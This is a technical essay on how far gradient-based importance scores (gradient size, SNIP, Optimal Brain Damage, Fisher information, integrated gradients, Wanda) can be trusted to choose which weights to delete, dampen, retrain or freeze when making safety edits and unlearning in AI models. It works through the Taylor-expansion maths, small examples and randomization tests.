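# How far gradient importance scores can be trusted as a basis for safety edits to AI models

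## What importance scores are and how safety edits use them

Gradient importance scores rank the parts of a neural network, or of its input, by how strongly the network's behaviour responds to a small change in each part. Researchers have long used them to explain single decisions, for instance by colouring the pixels that moved an image classifier towards its answer. They now also use them to choose where to make safety edits, which are changes to a model intended to make it safer. For example, a developer might delete the highest-ranked weights behind a model's answers to requests for malware, or lock the highest-ranked weights behind its refusals before a customer retrains it. How far to trust the rankings as a guide to these edits is unsettled, and the answer depends on the kind of edit because each kind uses the ranking differently.

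### Weights, loss and gradients

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a grid of other numbers, called weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function to the next layer. Training changes the weights, and a large language model has billions of them. In work on language models, a neuron usually means one row or column of a grid; a row holds all the weights that produce one number in the output. A layer of a transformer, the design behind most language models, is a bigger unit with several grids. Li, Su and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* that researchers disagree about which of these units to search for the source of a model's safe behaviour.

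The loss is a number that measures how badly the model does on some examples. For a language model, it is high when the model gives a low probability to the text that actually follows. The gradient for a weight is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. If raising a weight from 0.500 to 0.501 raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.003, the gradient for that weight is about 3. Training uses gradients to adjust each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. To score importance, a researcher computes the same gradients but leaves the weights unchanged, and takes a large value as a sign that the weight matters.

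Gradient importance scores are attractive because one backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every weight at once. Deleting weights one at a time and measuring the damage would be a more direct test of importance, but a model with eight billion weights would need eight billion trials. The drawback of using gradients is that they describe only the effect of very small changes, and deleting a weight is often a large change.

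### Scores that explain and scores that select

The older use of gradients is to score the importance of inputs. A researcher computes how the model's score for, say, "dog" responds to each pixel of a photograph and displays the result as a heatmap, or saliency map. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, a technical review by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), explains that it is hard to tell whether such a map is right because there is no ground truth for importance. The model makes one prediction from thousands of pixels, so endlessly many ways of dividing the credit among them fit equally well. Researchers therefore rely on axioms that a good method should satisfy, but the review warns that satisfying them does not guarantee a useful explanation.

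Importance scores for weights and neurons use much the same mathematics as saliency maps, but for a different purpose. People examine a saliency map and decide whether to believe it, without changing the model, whereas they use weight scores to choose which parts of the model to change. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that the two fields share their core techniques, including gradients, but have developed largely separately.

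*SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) explicitly modelled its "weight saliency map" on input saliency maps and noted that researchers had explored weight saliency less. *WSS-CL* (2025), another paper on making models forget, still called weight saliency "less mature". Most critical studies have likewise examined input saliency maps, while safety edits depend on scores for weights and neurons. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) notes that the standard removal tests were built for input features in classifiers, and that researchers rarely check directly whether neuron scores find the neurons with a causal role. The results for saliency maps give reason to suspect weight scores too, because the two share the same mathematics. They do not settle whether weight scores are reliable enough for editing, because a list of a million weights may still be useful with errors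 that would make a saliency map misleading.

### Four kinds of edit

The bluntest edit is to set high-scoring weights to zero. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) do this in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. They first collect answers to harmful requests from a jailbroken copy of the model, meaning one whose refusals they have bypassed. They then score each weight by how much harder those answers would be to produce without it. They also score the weights on ordinary instructions, to find and spare those that matter for harmless tasks. They set the remaining top scorers to zero, which is about 0.0005 to 0.001 per cent of the model, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with eight billion.

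A gentler kind of edit shrinks weights instead of deleting them. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, use it for unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain data. The examples to be forgotten are called the forget set, and those on which the model must still perform well are called the retain set. The paper's importance measure is the diagonal Fisher score, an average of squared gradients for each weight. Foster and colleagues explain that deleting every weight with a score above zero on the forget set would wreck the model, because most weights probably have such a score and the retain set needs many of them. So they compare each weight's score on the forget set with its score on the whole training set. They shrink only the weights that matter disproportionately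 to the forget set, and they shrink a weight more when the ratio of its first score to its second is higher.

Another approach is to retrain only the high-scoring weights. Fan and colleagues compute gradients on the forget set and select every weight whose gradient is at or above the median in size, which is half the network. They then train those weights on forget images with deliberately wrong labels and retain-set images with correct ones. They also adapted the procedure to stop an image generator from producing nudity. A ranking may be good enough to select half a network's weights but not good enough to select one weight in 100,000.

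Freezing works the other way round, by holding the high-scoring weights in place. It is useful because ordinary retraining can erode safe behaviour. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) considers companies that let customers fine-tune a model, or train it further on their own data. Even harmless data can make the model comply with dangerous requests afterwards, because learning the new task disturbs weights that the refusals depended on. One remedy the paper tests is elastic weight consolidation, which adds a penalty to the training loss whenever a weight moves away from its safe value. The penalty grows with the weight's diagonal Fisher score, so important weights can still move but incur a larger penalty. *Act on What You See* (2026) applies the same penalty to a robot that navigates among people. While the model learns from collisions when to slow down or stop, the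 penalty protects the considerate behaviour it had learned before.

The last kind of edit adds a behaviour by switching neurons off. To add refusal, Eswar and colleagues take 64 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts and compare how likely the model is to begin its reply with a compliant word, such as "Sure", or a refusing one, such as "Unfortunately". They give higher scores to neurons that push towards compliance more on the harmful prompts than on the harmless ones, and lower scores to neurons that the model needs for language in general. Setting the top-ranked neurons to zero tends to make the refusing words more likely than the compliant ones. They do no further training, so any change in behaviour comes from the choice of neurons.

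### From score to evaluation

All these edits follow one chain. Researchers compute a score for each part of the model, turn the ranking into a mask (the set of parts that the edit may change, or must leave alone), carry out the edit, and evaluate the result. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, give an unusually clear walkthrough:

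1. They put harmful questions to the model and have a second model judge how safe the answers are.
2. They compute the gradient of that safety rating for every weight, and multiply it by an estimate of how far the weight is likely to move during training.
3. The top 1 per cent of the ranking becomes the mask.
4. They then either retrain only those weights on safe answers, to make an unsafe model safer, or freeze them while the rest of the model learns a new task.

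They also test the ranking before relying on it. They add random noise to the top-ranked weights and count how often harmful requests then succeed on two other sets of questions. They compare this with adding noise to the same number of randomly chosen weights.

Each step involves choices that have little to do with the gradient itself, such as which examples to score on, how many weights to select, whether to rank them within each layer or across the whole model, and whether to exclude those that ordinary tasks need. Later steps can also hide a bad score, so a successful edit is weak evidence that the score behind it was good. Eswar and colleagues give the example of a model that is pruned using a poor ranking and then retrained. The retraining repairs the damage, the model does well on the final test, and nobody learns that the ranking was wrong.

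The usual control is a matched random mask, which has the same number of components as the real mask, and sometimes the same number in each layer, but with the components chosen at random. If an edit works equally well with the random mask, its success comes from the editing procedure, not the importance scores. Matching by layer matters because the scores might identify the right layers but be no better than chance at identifying the right components within them.

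### Four properties of a trustworthy score

Li and colleagues propose three tests for a "safety region", a set of weights, neurons or layers said to be responsible for a model's safe behaviour. Changing the region should change how the model handles harmful requests, the change should leave its other abilities intact, and different sets of harmful questions should lead to the same region. The first three properties below apply these tests to importance scores. The fourth matters when someone has a motive to mislead.

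A score is faithful if its ranking matches what happens when someone changes the ranked parts. This is a minimum requirement, and more than one ranking can meet it. Eswar and colleagues call a method faithful when zeroing its top neurons has the intended effect and zeroing random neurons in the same layers does not. They don't claim that only those top neurons would produce the effect.

A score is specific if it picks out parts that serve the target behaviour and not parts that serve everything the model does. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, show how a faithful score can fall short here. They selected 1,000 weights that help a model give in to a user's mistaken belief, and zeroed them. The model gave in less often, and its general abilities stayed close to what they had been. But it also became less willing to accept corrections from reliable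 sources such as experts and reference works. The weights did affect sycophancy. They also served a useful habit that the standard benchmarks had not measured. (Eswar and colleagues use "specific" more narrowly, for an edit that beats the random mask; these 1,000 weights could pass that check and still do the other damage.)

A ranking is stable if it stays much the same when the data sample, the random seed or the scoring settings change. The common measure is overlap, or IoU, which is the number of weights that all the masks share divided by the number that appear in at least one. Overlap can be lower than one might expect. Two masks of 100 weights with 50 in common have an overlap of 50 out of 150, or 0.33, and with ten masks a weight counts as shared only if it is in all ten. A stable ranking is also not necessarily a good one. Ranking weights by size alone uses no data, so it gives the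 same list for any sample of harmful questions, but that list may be useless.

The remaining property is that a score should be hard to manipulate, meaning that nobody should be able to change it much without changing the model's behaviour. Implementation invariance, an axiom in Wang and colleagues' review, comes close to this for saliency maps. It requires that two models with the same outputs for every input receive the same scores. This requirement makes sense for pixels but is hard even to state for weights, because the weights are the implementation, and two networks that behave identically can have different weights. Resistance to manipulation matters most when the person who edits or inspects a model did not train it.

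### What each edit needs from its score

Deletion is the hardest edit to get right if the aim is to remove knowledge, because the score must identify every copy, and anything it misses can be recovered. Orgad and colleagues found that their edited models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the dangers, and that a little further training on harmful examples largely brought the harmful answers back. They conclude that their edits disrupted the production of such answers but did not erase what the model knew. That may be enough for a model that stays on its developer's servers, but it is a poor guarantee for one whose weights anybody can download and retrain. False positives also do damage in deletion, because every weight zeroed by mistake removes something useful.

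Retraining depends less on accurate scores, because training determines how each weight should move and the mask mainly has to contain enough weights through which the behaviour can change. The standard is stricter if the goal is real unlearning. Fan and colleagues compare their results with a model trained from scratch without the forgotten data, and a mask that allows retraining to suppress old knowledge without removing it would fall short of that standard.

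With freezing, missing an important weight is worse than including an unnecessary one. The mask has to cover everything the behaviour depends on, including weights in earlier layers that feed the frozen ones, because freezing a refusal neuron helps little if training alters the signals that reach it. Freezing a few weights too many only leaves the model less room to learn. If a second sample of harmful questions gives a rather different mask, the first mask may well have left something out. A graded penalty reduces the problem, since a weight just below the cut-off keeps some protection, but a weight that wrongly scores near zero gets almost none.

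To add a behaviour, an edit needs only one set of neurons that works. Eswar and colleagues found that two scoring methods could both install refusal, even though the sets they chose overlapped by only 3 to 6 per cent. The low overlap does no harm if the goal is to make a model refuse, provided that the edit doesn't change how the model handles ordinary requests, but it would count as a failure in a search for the single location of refusal.

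Evidence for one kind of edit therefore does not carry over to another. Eswar and colleagues claim that their neurons are sufficient for the effect, but make no claim about whether they are necessary. Orgad and colleagues claim that their weights are necessary but not sufficient: removing them weakens the behaviour, but a model that keeps only those weights collapses. Qi and colleagues use the same ranking both to retrain weights and to freeze them. Good results from retraining the top 1 per cent would show that those weights can make a model safer, but not that freezing them protects everything that keeps it safe.

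## What the scores calculate and what they leave out

Most gradient importance scores estimate how much a model's loss would change if one of its weights changed. They differ in the size of change they assume and in how much information about the loss's shape they use. Both choices appear in the Taylor expansion, a formula that approximates a function near a point from its slope and curvature at that point.

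### Slope, curvature and interaction

Suppose a model has only two weights, and somebody changes the first by d₁ and the second by d₂. The Taylor expansion of the loss is then

change in loss ≈ g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + ½h₁₁d₁² + ½h₂₂d₂² + h₁₂d₁d₂

Here g₁ and g₂ are the gradients. The curvature h₁₁ is the rate at which the first weight's gradient changes as that weight moves, and h₂₂ is the same for the second weight. The interaction h₁₂ is the rate at which one weight's gradient changes as the other weight moves. Further terms multiply three or more changes together and hardly matter while the changes are small.

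In a model with n weights, the curvatures and interactions form an n × n table called the Hessian, with the curvatures on the diagonal and the interactions everywhere else. To score a single weight, a researcher keeps some terms, drops the rest and chooses a value for d, the change in the weight. Deleting a weight w means setting d = −w.

### Gradient size, and weight times gradient

The simplest choice is to keep only the slope term and to assume the same small step for every weight. The ranking then depends only on the size of the gradient, as Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2024), in *Loss-Free Machine Unlearning*, point out. SalUn, the unlearning method of Fan and colleagues, uses this score. With L_f for the loss on the forget set, its mask is

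mask = 1 if |∂L_f/∂w| ≥ γ, and 0 otherwise

where γ is the threshold, normally the median. L_f is an average over the whole forget set, so positive and negative gradients can cancel before the absolute value comes in. If a weight has a gradient of +3 on one image and −3 on another, its score is zero, although it matters to both.

The score may also fail to pick out weights specific to the forget set if the model was trained on that set, as it usually was in unlearning. At a minimum of the training loss, the total gradient for every weight is zero, so the forget set's contribution must cancel the retain set's. Each weight's gradients on the two sets are then equal in size and opposite in sign, and both sets give the same ranking. Real training stops short of an exact minimum and often adds a penalty on large weights, so the match is only approximate, but the doubt remains and only tests of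 SalUn masks can settle it. The argument is weaker for harmful answers that the model never learned to give, because training has not pushed their gradients towards cancellation.

Gradient size is a natural score for retraining, since ordinary training moves the weights with the largest gradients fastest. It suits deletion less well, because deleting a large weight is a bigger step than deleting a small one. Putting d = −w into the slope term gives −w × g, and Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018) use the size of this product as the score in *SNIP*. They gave every connection a switch c, with 1 for on and 0 for off. To avoid testing the switches one at a time, they let c vary smoothly and calculated how fast the loss changes as c starts to fall from 1. The weight enters the network as c × w, so this rate is the weight times its gradient, as *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022)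 shows.

Gradient size and weight times gradient can rank the same weights in opposite orders. For example, a weight of 0.01 with a gradient of 5 ranks above a weight of 2 with a gradient of 0.1 by gradient size, but below it by weight times gradient, where the scores are 0.05 and 0.2. The product also has the advantage of staying the same under certain rescalings of the weights that change the raw gradients but not the model's outputs.

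Lee and colleagues designed SNIP to be used before training, to keep the connections through which a network could learn. For that purpose it didn't matter whether removing a connection would raise or lower the loss, so they took the absolute value of the score. The direction usually does matter to somebody deleting weights from a finished model. If the loss measures how unlikely the model is to give harmful answers, deleting a weight with a positive −w × g makes those answers less likely, and deleting one with a negative value makes them more likely. Ranking by absolute value doesn't distinguish between the two. Lee and colleagues also warned that overly large weights can push a network into flat regions where its gradients carry no information. Their remedy was to choose the starting weights carefully, which isn't possible with a model that somebody else has already trained.

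### Optimal Brain Damage

Pruning means deleting weights to make a network smaller, and one of its classic methods uses curvature instead of slope. Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, started from the full expansion and made three simplifications. They assumed that training had reached a minimum, which removes the slope terms. They assumed that deleting several weights costs the sum of what each deletion costs alone, which removes the interactions. And they took the higher terms to be negligible. What remains for each weight is

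score = ½ × h × w²

Le Cun and colleagues tested their scores on a network with 2,578 adjustable weights that read handwritten digits. Deleting the lowest-scoring weights first did much less damage than deleting the smallest weights first, and random deletion did so much damage that its curve would not fit on the same chart. The predicted loss agreed well with the measured loss for about the first 800 deletions, or 30 per cent of the weights. After that, the damage was greater than predicted. They attributed the gap to interactions between weights, which matter more as deletions accumulate, and to higher-order terms, which matter more when the deleted weights are large.

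That result is encouraging for pruning but less so for safety edits. Pruning removes the weights with the lowest scores, where the predicted change is small and the expansion is most reliable. An edit meant to remove a behaviour deletes the weights with the highest scores, where the intended change is large and the expansion is least reliable.

Optimal Brain Damage also drops the slope term, which SalUn relies on. The two are compatible only because they use different losses. The slope of the full training loss is zero at its minimum, but the slope of a loss on selected examples need not be zero there. Some recent unlearning work returns to curvature. *Sharpness-Aware Parameter Selection for Machine Unlearning* (Malekmohammadi, Lee and Xiong, 2025) updates only the weights with the largest curvature. It omits the factor w² because it retrains those weights instead of deleting them.

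### What the interactions hold

Dropping the off-diagonal terms means ignoring interactions between weights. Suppose the loss is ½(a + b − 2)² and training ends at a = b = 1, where the loss is zero. Both curvatures are 1. Deleting either weight raises the loss to 0.5, exactly as Optimal Brain Damage predicts. Deleting both raises it to 2, although the two scores add up to only 1, because the scores omit the interaction between the weights. With a loss of ½(a − b)², the scores overestimate the damage. They again add up to 1, but deleting both weights leaves the loss at zero because the weights were balancing each other.

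Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, found large interactions between weights in every problem they examined. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, uses the whole Hessian to estimate the loss after one weight is set to zero and all the others are adjusted to compensate. They tested it on a network of nine weights that had learned XOR, a function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They compared it with two simpler methods, which delete either the smallest weight or the weight with the lowest Optimal Brain Damage score. In one training run, each of the three methods chose a different weight, and after either simpler method's deletion, no further training could make the network solve XOR. In other runs the simpler methods sometimes chose correctly, but only Optimal Brain Surgeon did so every time.

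The distinction between the two questions also applies to language models, though they are far larger than a network with nine weights. A diagonal score estimates the damage from deleting a weight while every other weight stays fixed. But anyone who downloads an edited model can retrain it, and then the relevant number is the damage that remains after the other weights have adjusted. In the first example above, once a is deleted, b can move to 2 and bring the loss back to zero, so a weight can have a high diagonal score and still be easy to replace. Calculating the full table is impractical for a large model, since eight billion weights would need 64 billion billion entries.

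### Fisher information, true and empirical

Even the diagonal of the Hessian takes extra work to compute, and many researchers use Fisher information in its place. The diagonal Fisher score for a weight is the average squared gradient of the log-probability that the model gives to an answer:

F = average over inputs x, and over answers y drawn from the model, of (∂ log p(y|x) / ∂w)²

The average squared gradient equals the average curvature of the loss because the probabilities of all possible answers to an input add up to 1 whatever the weight is. If p′ is the rate at which an answer's probability p changes with the weight, and p″ is the rate at which p′ changes, then the second derivative of log p is p″/p − (p′/p)². When this is averaged over all answers, weighted by their probabilities, the first term becomes the sum of p″, which is zero because the total probability never changes. The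 second term becomes minus the average squared gradient. Since the loss is −log p, its average curvature has the opposite sign, which makes it equal to the average squared gradient.

This derivation averages over possible answers, weighting each by the probability the model gives it, and the result depends on that weighting. The true Fisher score therefore equals the curvature the loss would have if the labels came from the model. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, show that for standard losses it also approaches the curvature of the actual training loss as the model's errors shrink.

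Much code uses the labels in the data instead of drawing answers from the model. This gives the empirical Fisher score, which can be very different. For example, if a question has two possible answers, the model gives 99 per cent to the correct one, and a weight directly raises or lowers the log-odds of that answer, then the gradient of the log-probability is 0.01 for the correct answer and −0.99 for the wrong one.

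| Answer used for the score | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn from the model (true Fisher) | 0.99 × 0.01² + 0.01 × 0.99² | 0.0099 |
| Correct answer, as in the data (empirical) | 0.01² | 0.0001 |
| Wrong answer, if the data contain it (empirical) | 0.99² | 0.98 |

The true curvature here is 0.0099. The empirical score is 99 times too low if the data contain the answer the model expects and 99 times too high if they contain the other answer. Kunstner and colleagues note that when a large network fits its training data almost perfectly, the empirical score falls towards zero but the curvature generally does not. They find that the two versions agree only if the model can represent the true distribution of the data and has seen enough data for its size, and they think both conditions are unlikely to hold in practice. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*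 (2014) had called the empirical version considerably less useful as a measure of curvature.

In safety work, the error can easily make the score too high. A model that refuses harmful requests gives harmful answers a low probability, so an empirical Fisher score computed on those answers resembles the last row of the table. A high score there partly reflects that low probability. The score may still help find weights that affect the answer, but it no longer measures curvature.

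Sampling one answer from the model for each input would give an unbiased estimate of the true score, and Kunstner and colleagues point out that this takes no more computation than using the label. Labels are still popular, and the terminology is used loosely. For example, *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026) defines the "diagonal Fisher" using observed labels and computes it on a random batch of fixed size.

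Freezing uses curvature most directly. Elastic weight consolidation, the penalty that holds important weights near their old values, adds ½ × λ × F × d² to the loss for each weight, where d is the distance the weight has moved and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This is the curvature term of the Taylor expansion with F in place of h. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compares five ways of calculating F for this penalty. A small image network learned five tasks in turn, each a choice between two of ten classes, in 30 runs per method.

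| How F was calculated | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| All answers, all training data | 84.9 |
| All answers, 500 training examples | 84.6 |
| One answer drawn from the model | 83.8 |
| Observed label (empirical Fisher) | 83.3 |
| Observed labels, gradients added up in batches before squaring | 83.4 |
| No penalty | 69.5 |

van de Ven concludes that researchers short of computing power should use fewer examples and not a cruder formula. The evidence for that is modest. The gap between the best method and the empirical Fisher is 1.6 percentage points, about 1.6 times its own standard error if one treats the runs as independent, whereas every version beat no penalty by about 14 points. A rough score seems good enough for a graded penalty on a small network. The formula mattered more for the strength of the penalty: on an easier set of tasks, the batched version needed a λ orders of magnitude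 larger than the exact version did. A developer who copies λ from another paper may therefore end up with far too much protection or almost none.

The batched version of the Fisher score adds gradients before squaring them, so positive and negative values can cancel. Squaring first gives the weight with gradients of +3 and −3 a score of 9, while adding first gives it 0. When the batch is the whole dataset, the score is the square of the total gradient, which ranks weights exactly as SalUn's score does.

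The scores so far differ along two lines: whether they use slope or curvature, and what step they assume.

| | Same small step for every weight | Deletion (d = −w) |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | Gradient size: Fan and colleagues | Weight × gradient: Lee and colleagues |
| Curvature | Curvature alone: Malekmohammadi and colleagues; the diagonal Fisher score as an estimate of it | ½ × curvature × weight²: Le Cun and colleagues |

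Qi and colleagues' safety score is a variation on the one in the slope row that uses an estimate of each weight's likely movement as the step.

### Selective Synaptic Dampening, step by step

Selective Synaptic Dampening, the unlearning method of Foster and colleagues, turns diagonal Fisher scores into an edit with two settings, α and λ:

1. Calculate the Fisher score of every weight on the full training set. Call it F_D. This happens once, and the developer can then discard the data and keep only the scores.
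2. Calculate the score of every weight on the forget set. Call it F_f.
3. Select a weight if F_f > α × F_D.
4. Multiply each selected weight by β, which is λ × F_D / F_f or 1, whichever is smaller. Leave all the others alone.

The full training set is used in place of the retain set because scores based on the retain set would have to be recalculated after each request to forget something. This makes little difference as long as the forget set is a small part of the data.

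With α = 10 and λ = 1, a weight that scores 0.02 on the training set and 0.1 on the forget set has a ratio of 5, so the edit leaves it unchanged. If its forget-set score were 0.3, the ratio would be 15 and the edit would shrink the weight to one fifteenth of its size. Foster and colleagues introduced shrinking because deletion treats a weight just over the threshold the same as one far beyond it. But a selected weight keeps at most λ/α of its size, so at these settings a weight with a ratio of 9.9 is unchanged, while one with a ratio of 10.1 loses 90 per cent of its size. The settings for forgetting a person's face were α = 50 and λ = 0.1, so every selected weight lost at least 99.8 per cent of its size. Shrinking weights that much is nearly the same as deleting them, so the scores need to be as reliable as they would for deletion.

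Foster and colleagues justify the score by saying that the diagonal Fisher equals the second derivative of the loss. *Loss-Free Machine Unlearning*, by the same three authors, explains that in practice one squares the gradients of the loss, which requires the true labels. This gives the empirical Fisher, for which the equality need not hold. Comparing two scores reduces the problem, since an error that inflates both by the same factor cancels in the ratio, but the error doesn't cancel if the model fits the two sets differently. If the model has memorised examples almost perfectly, their gradients are tiny and few weights may pass the test. Examples that the model predicts poorly have large gradients for nearly every weight, so too many may pass.

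The later paper replaces the Fisher score with one that needs no labels and measures how strongly the squared length of the model's output vector responds to each weight. The results were similar overall, which suggests that the exact formula is not critical for these image classifiers. The threshold, set by α, was critical. When a classifier had to forget rockets, values of α from 5 to 25 reduced its accuracy on rockets to zero and kept its accuracy on everything else at 75 to 76 per cent. With α = 1, accuracy on everything else fell to 17 per cent, and with α = 50, the classifier still recognised 72 per cent of the rockets.

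### Two weights that back each other up

Better estimates of slope and curvature do not help if the loss is flat where the model sits. The smallest useful example has two weights, a and b, both equal to 1, and the output

f = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b)

ReLU is a common step in neural networks that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into zero.

| | 1 − a − b | ReLU | Output f |
|---|---|---|---|
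| Both weights present | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| a deleted | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| b deleted | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both deleted | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The output depends entirely on the weights a and b, but the gradient scores don't show this. With both weights present, the input to the ReLU is −1. A small change in a or b leaves it negative, so the output stays at 1 and both gradients are 0. Weight times gradient, the squared gradients, the curvatures and the interaction are also 0. Because the whole Hessian is zero, Optimal Brain Surgeon can't measure the weights' importance either.

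The example combines two faults that call for different remedies. One is saturation, where a part has already had its full effect, so weakening it slightly doesn't change the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example with saturation alone, f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2. The gradient there is 0, but a simple deletion test detects the effect of x, because setting x to zero takes the output from 1 to 0.

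The other fault is that gradient scores miss redundant weights. If either of two weights is enough on its own, deleting one changes nothing while the other remains, so a test that deletes single weights misses their importance too. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) makes the same point against both kinds of method, using inputs in place of weights.

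If a model has two separate routes to a refusal, either of which is enough on its own, a gradient score may rank both at the bottom. A freezing mask would then protect neither, and later training could gradually remove both. If the model holds two copies of some dangerous knowledge, an edit that deletes the highest-scoring parts may miss both copies, or remove one and leave the other working.

Two common practices reduce the risk. One is scoring on varied examples. Suppose a and b both multiply an input, which was 1 in the table. With an input of 0.4, the ReLU receives 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so both weights have a gradient of 0.4 and an average over many inputs would give them nonzero scores. The other is deleting a few weights at a time and then rescoring, as "Optimal Brain Damage" recommends. If b were 0.9 and the input were 1, deleting a would raise b's gradient from 0 to 1. But with b at exactly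 1, deleting a makes the ReLU's input 0, where the slope is undefined and common software reports 0, so rescoring would still miss b.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients is a direct answer to saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues start from a baseline at which the feature of interest is absent, such as a black image, and move in a straight line to the real input. They average the gradient along the way and multiply by the distance travelled:

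score of xᵢ = (xᵢ − baselineᵢ) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the line

In the two-weight example, with a baseline of zero, both weights grow together from 0 to 1. Until they reach 0.5, the ReLU's input is positive and each gradient is 1. After that, each gradient is 0. Each gradient therefore averages 0.5 over a distance of 1, so each weight scores 0.5. The scores add up to 1, which is the difference between the output at the baseline and the output at the end. This property, called completeness, always holds for integrated gradients.

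The method thus finds both weights, but it doesn't reveal that they are copies. Two other small networks give the same scores at a = b = 1:

| Output | Gradient for each weight | Output after deleting one | Output after deleting both | Integrated gradients for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b): either weight is enough | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (a + b)/2: each weight adds half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
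| ReLU(a + b − 1): both weights are needed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

An editor must delete both weights to switch off the output in the first network, but only one in the third. Integrated gradients does not distinguish these cases, but the plain gradient does, and it correctly predicts the effect of deleting one weight in all three networks. It misleads only when someone infers the effect of deleting two weights from the effect of deleting one.

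The scores also depend on the path from the baseline. If a rises to 1 before b starts to move, a receives the entire score of 1 and b receives 0, and completeness still holds. Sundararajan and colleagues argued for the straight line because it treats interchangeable inputs alike, and claimed that it is the only single path to do so. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and offers four new sets of axioms that do single out the method. A uniqueness proof shows which method follows from the axioms, but not whether those axioms are the right ones for choosing which weights to edit.

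Applying the method to weights also means calculating gradients for models nobody trained, such as a language model with all its weights halved. These gradients may bear little relation to those of the real model, whereas a black image is at least a possible input. The averaging also takes more computation. For inputs, Sundararajan and colleagues report 20 to 300 gradient calculations in place of one.

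### Relevance propagation and attribution patching

Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output backwards through the network, dividing each neuron's share among the neurons that fed it. It aims to explain where the output came from, whereas a plain gradient describes only how the output would respond to a small change. But *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) shows that in piecewise-linear networks, such as those using ReLUs, the original form of the method reduces to the input times its gradient. Wang and colleagues report the same equivalence, up to a scaling factor, for a common version. This product is the counterpart of SNIP for inputs, and it is zero for both parts of the backup example.

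Other versions compare each neuron with its value at a baseline. One of these, DeepLIFT by Shrikumar and colleagues, gives 0.5 to each part. Such methods can give different scores to two networks with identical outputs, because changes measured over large steps, unlike gradients, do not combine exactly from one layer to the next. Sundararajan and colleagues raise this objection to both DeepLIFT and relevance propagation.

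The plain gradient also doesn't measure how far a neuron's value moves between inputs, which attribution patching takes into account. A researcher runs a language model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as a harmful request and a harmless one with similar wording. The direct experiment, activation patching, copies a neuron's value from one run into the other and measures the effect on the answer, but it needs a new run for every neuron. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together by multiplying each neuron's gradient by the difference between its two values. This difference is a realistic change in the neuron's value, whereas setting the value to zero may not be. The estimate still extends a straight line from one point, so saturation can make it wrong. To reduce this error, researchers sometimes average the gradient over several points between the two runs, as integrated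 gradients does.

### Wanda, a score without gradients

Wanda, a method for pruning language models, avoids all these problems with slopes by not using any. Its score for a weight is the weight's size times the overall size of the signals that reach it on some sample text:

score = |w| × √(sum of the squared input signals)

A neuron's raw output is a sum of weights times inputs, so deleting one weight w removes exactly w times its input from that sum. The score is the total size of these removed terms over the sample. Calculating it requires no Taylor expansion, only forward runs of the model. Pruners then usually compare weights that feed the same output and remove those with the lowest scores.

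In the backup example, if a and b each multiply an input of 1, both score 1, so saturation does not lower their scores. But they would score 1 even if a later layer ignored the neuron. Wanda measures the disturbance inside one layer, and its formula does not include the model's answer or any loss. The scores can therefore relate to safety only through the choice of sample text. A weight that carries strong signals on harmful prompts gets a high score whether it helps the model refuse, comply or just parse the sentence.

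## Randomization tests: whether a score depends on what the model learned

The doubt about Wanda's scores also applies to gradient scores, because a gradient depends on the input and the network's architecture as well as on what the network has learned. Researchers can test how much the learning matters by destroying it and checking whether the scores change. They first did this with saliency maps, and the results started a dispute about the test itself. Others ran a similar test on weight scores, which is more relevant to safety edits.

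### The two tests

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests. The first replaces trained weights with random ones and compares the saliency maps for the same image before and after. They did this in three ways:

- They replaced all the weights at once.
- They started at the output layer and worked down, randomizing one more layer at each step.
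- They randomized one layer and left all the others trained.

The second test breaks the link between images and labels. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trained a new network until it gave the assigned label for more than 95 per cent of the training images. The network could do this only by memorising, and its accuracy on new images was no better than chance. They then compared this network's maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. They argue that if a map of a CT scan stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map does not explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

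They ran the weight test on Inception v3, a large classifier trained on the ImageNet photographs, and on small networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (items of clothing). They ran the label test only on the small networks. They compared maps mainly by rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. They calculated it for both signed scores and absolute values. For the photographs, they added structural similarity, which compares two pictures patch by patch, and a measure based on the directions of edges.

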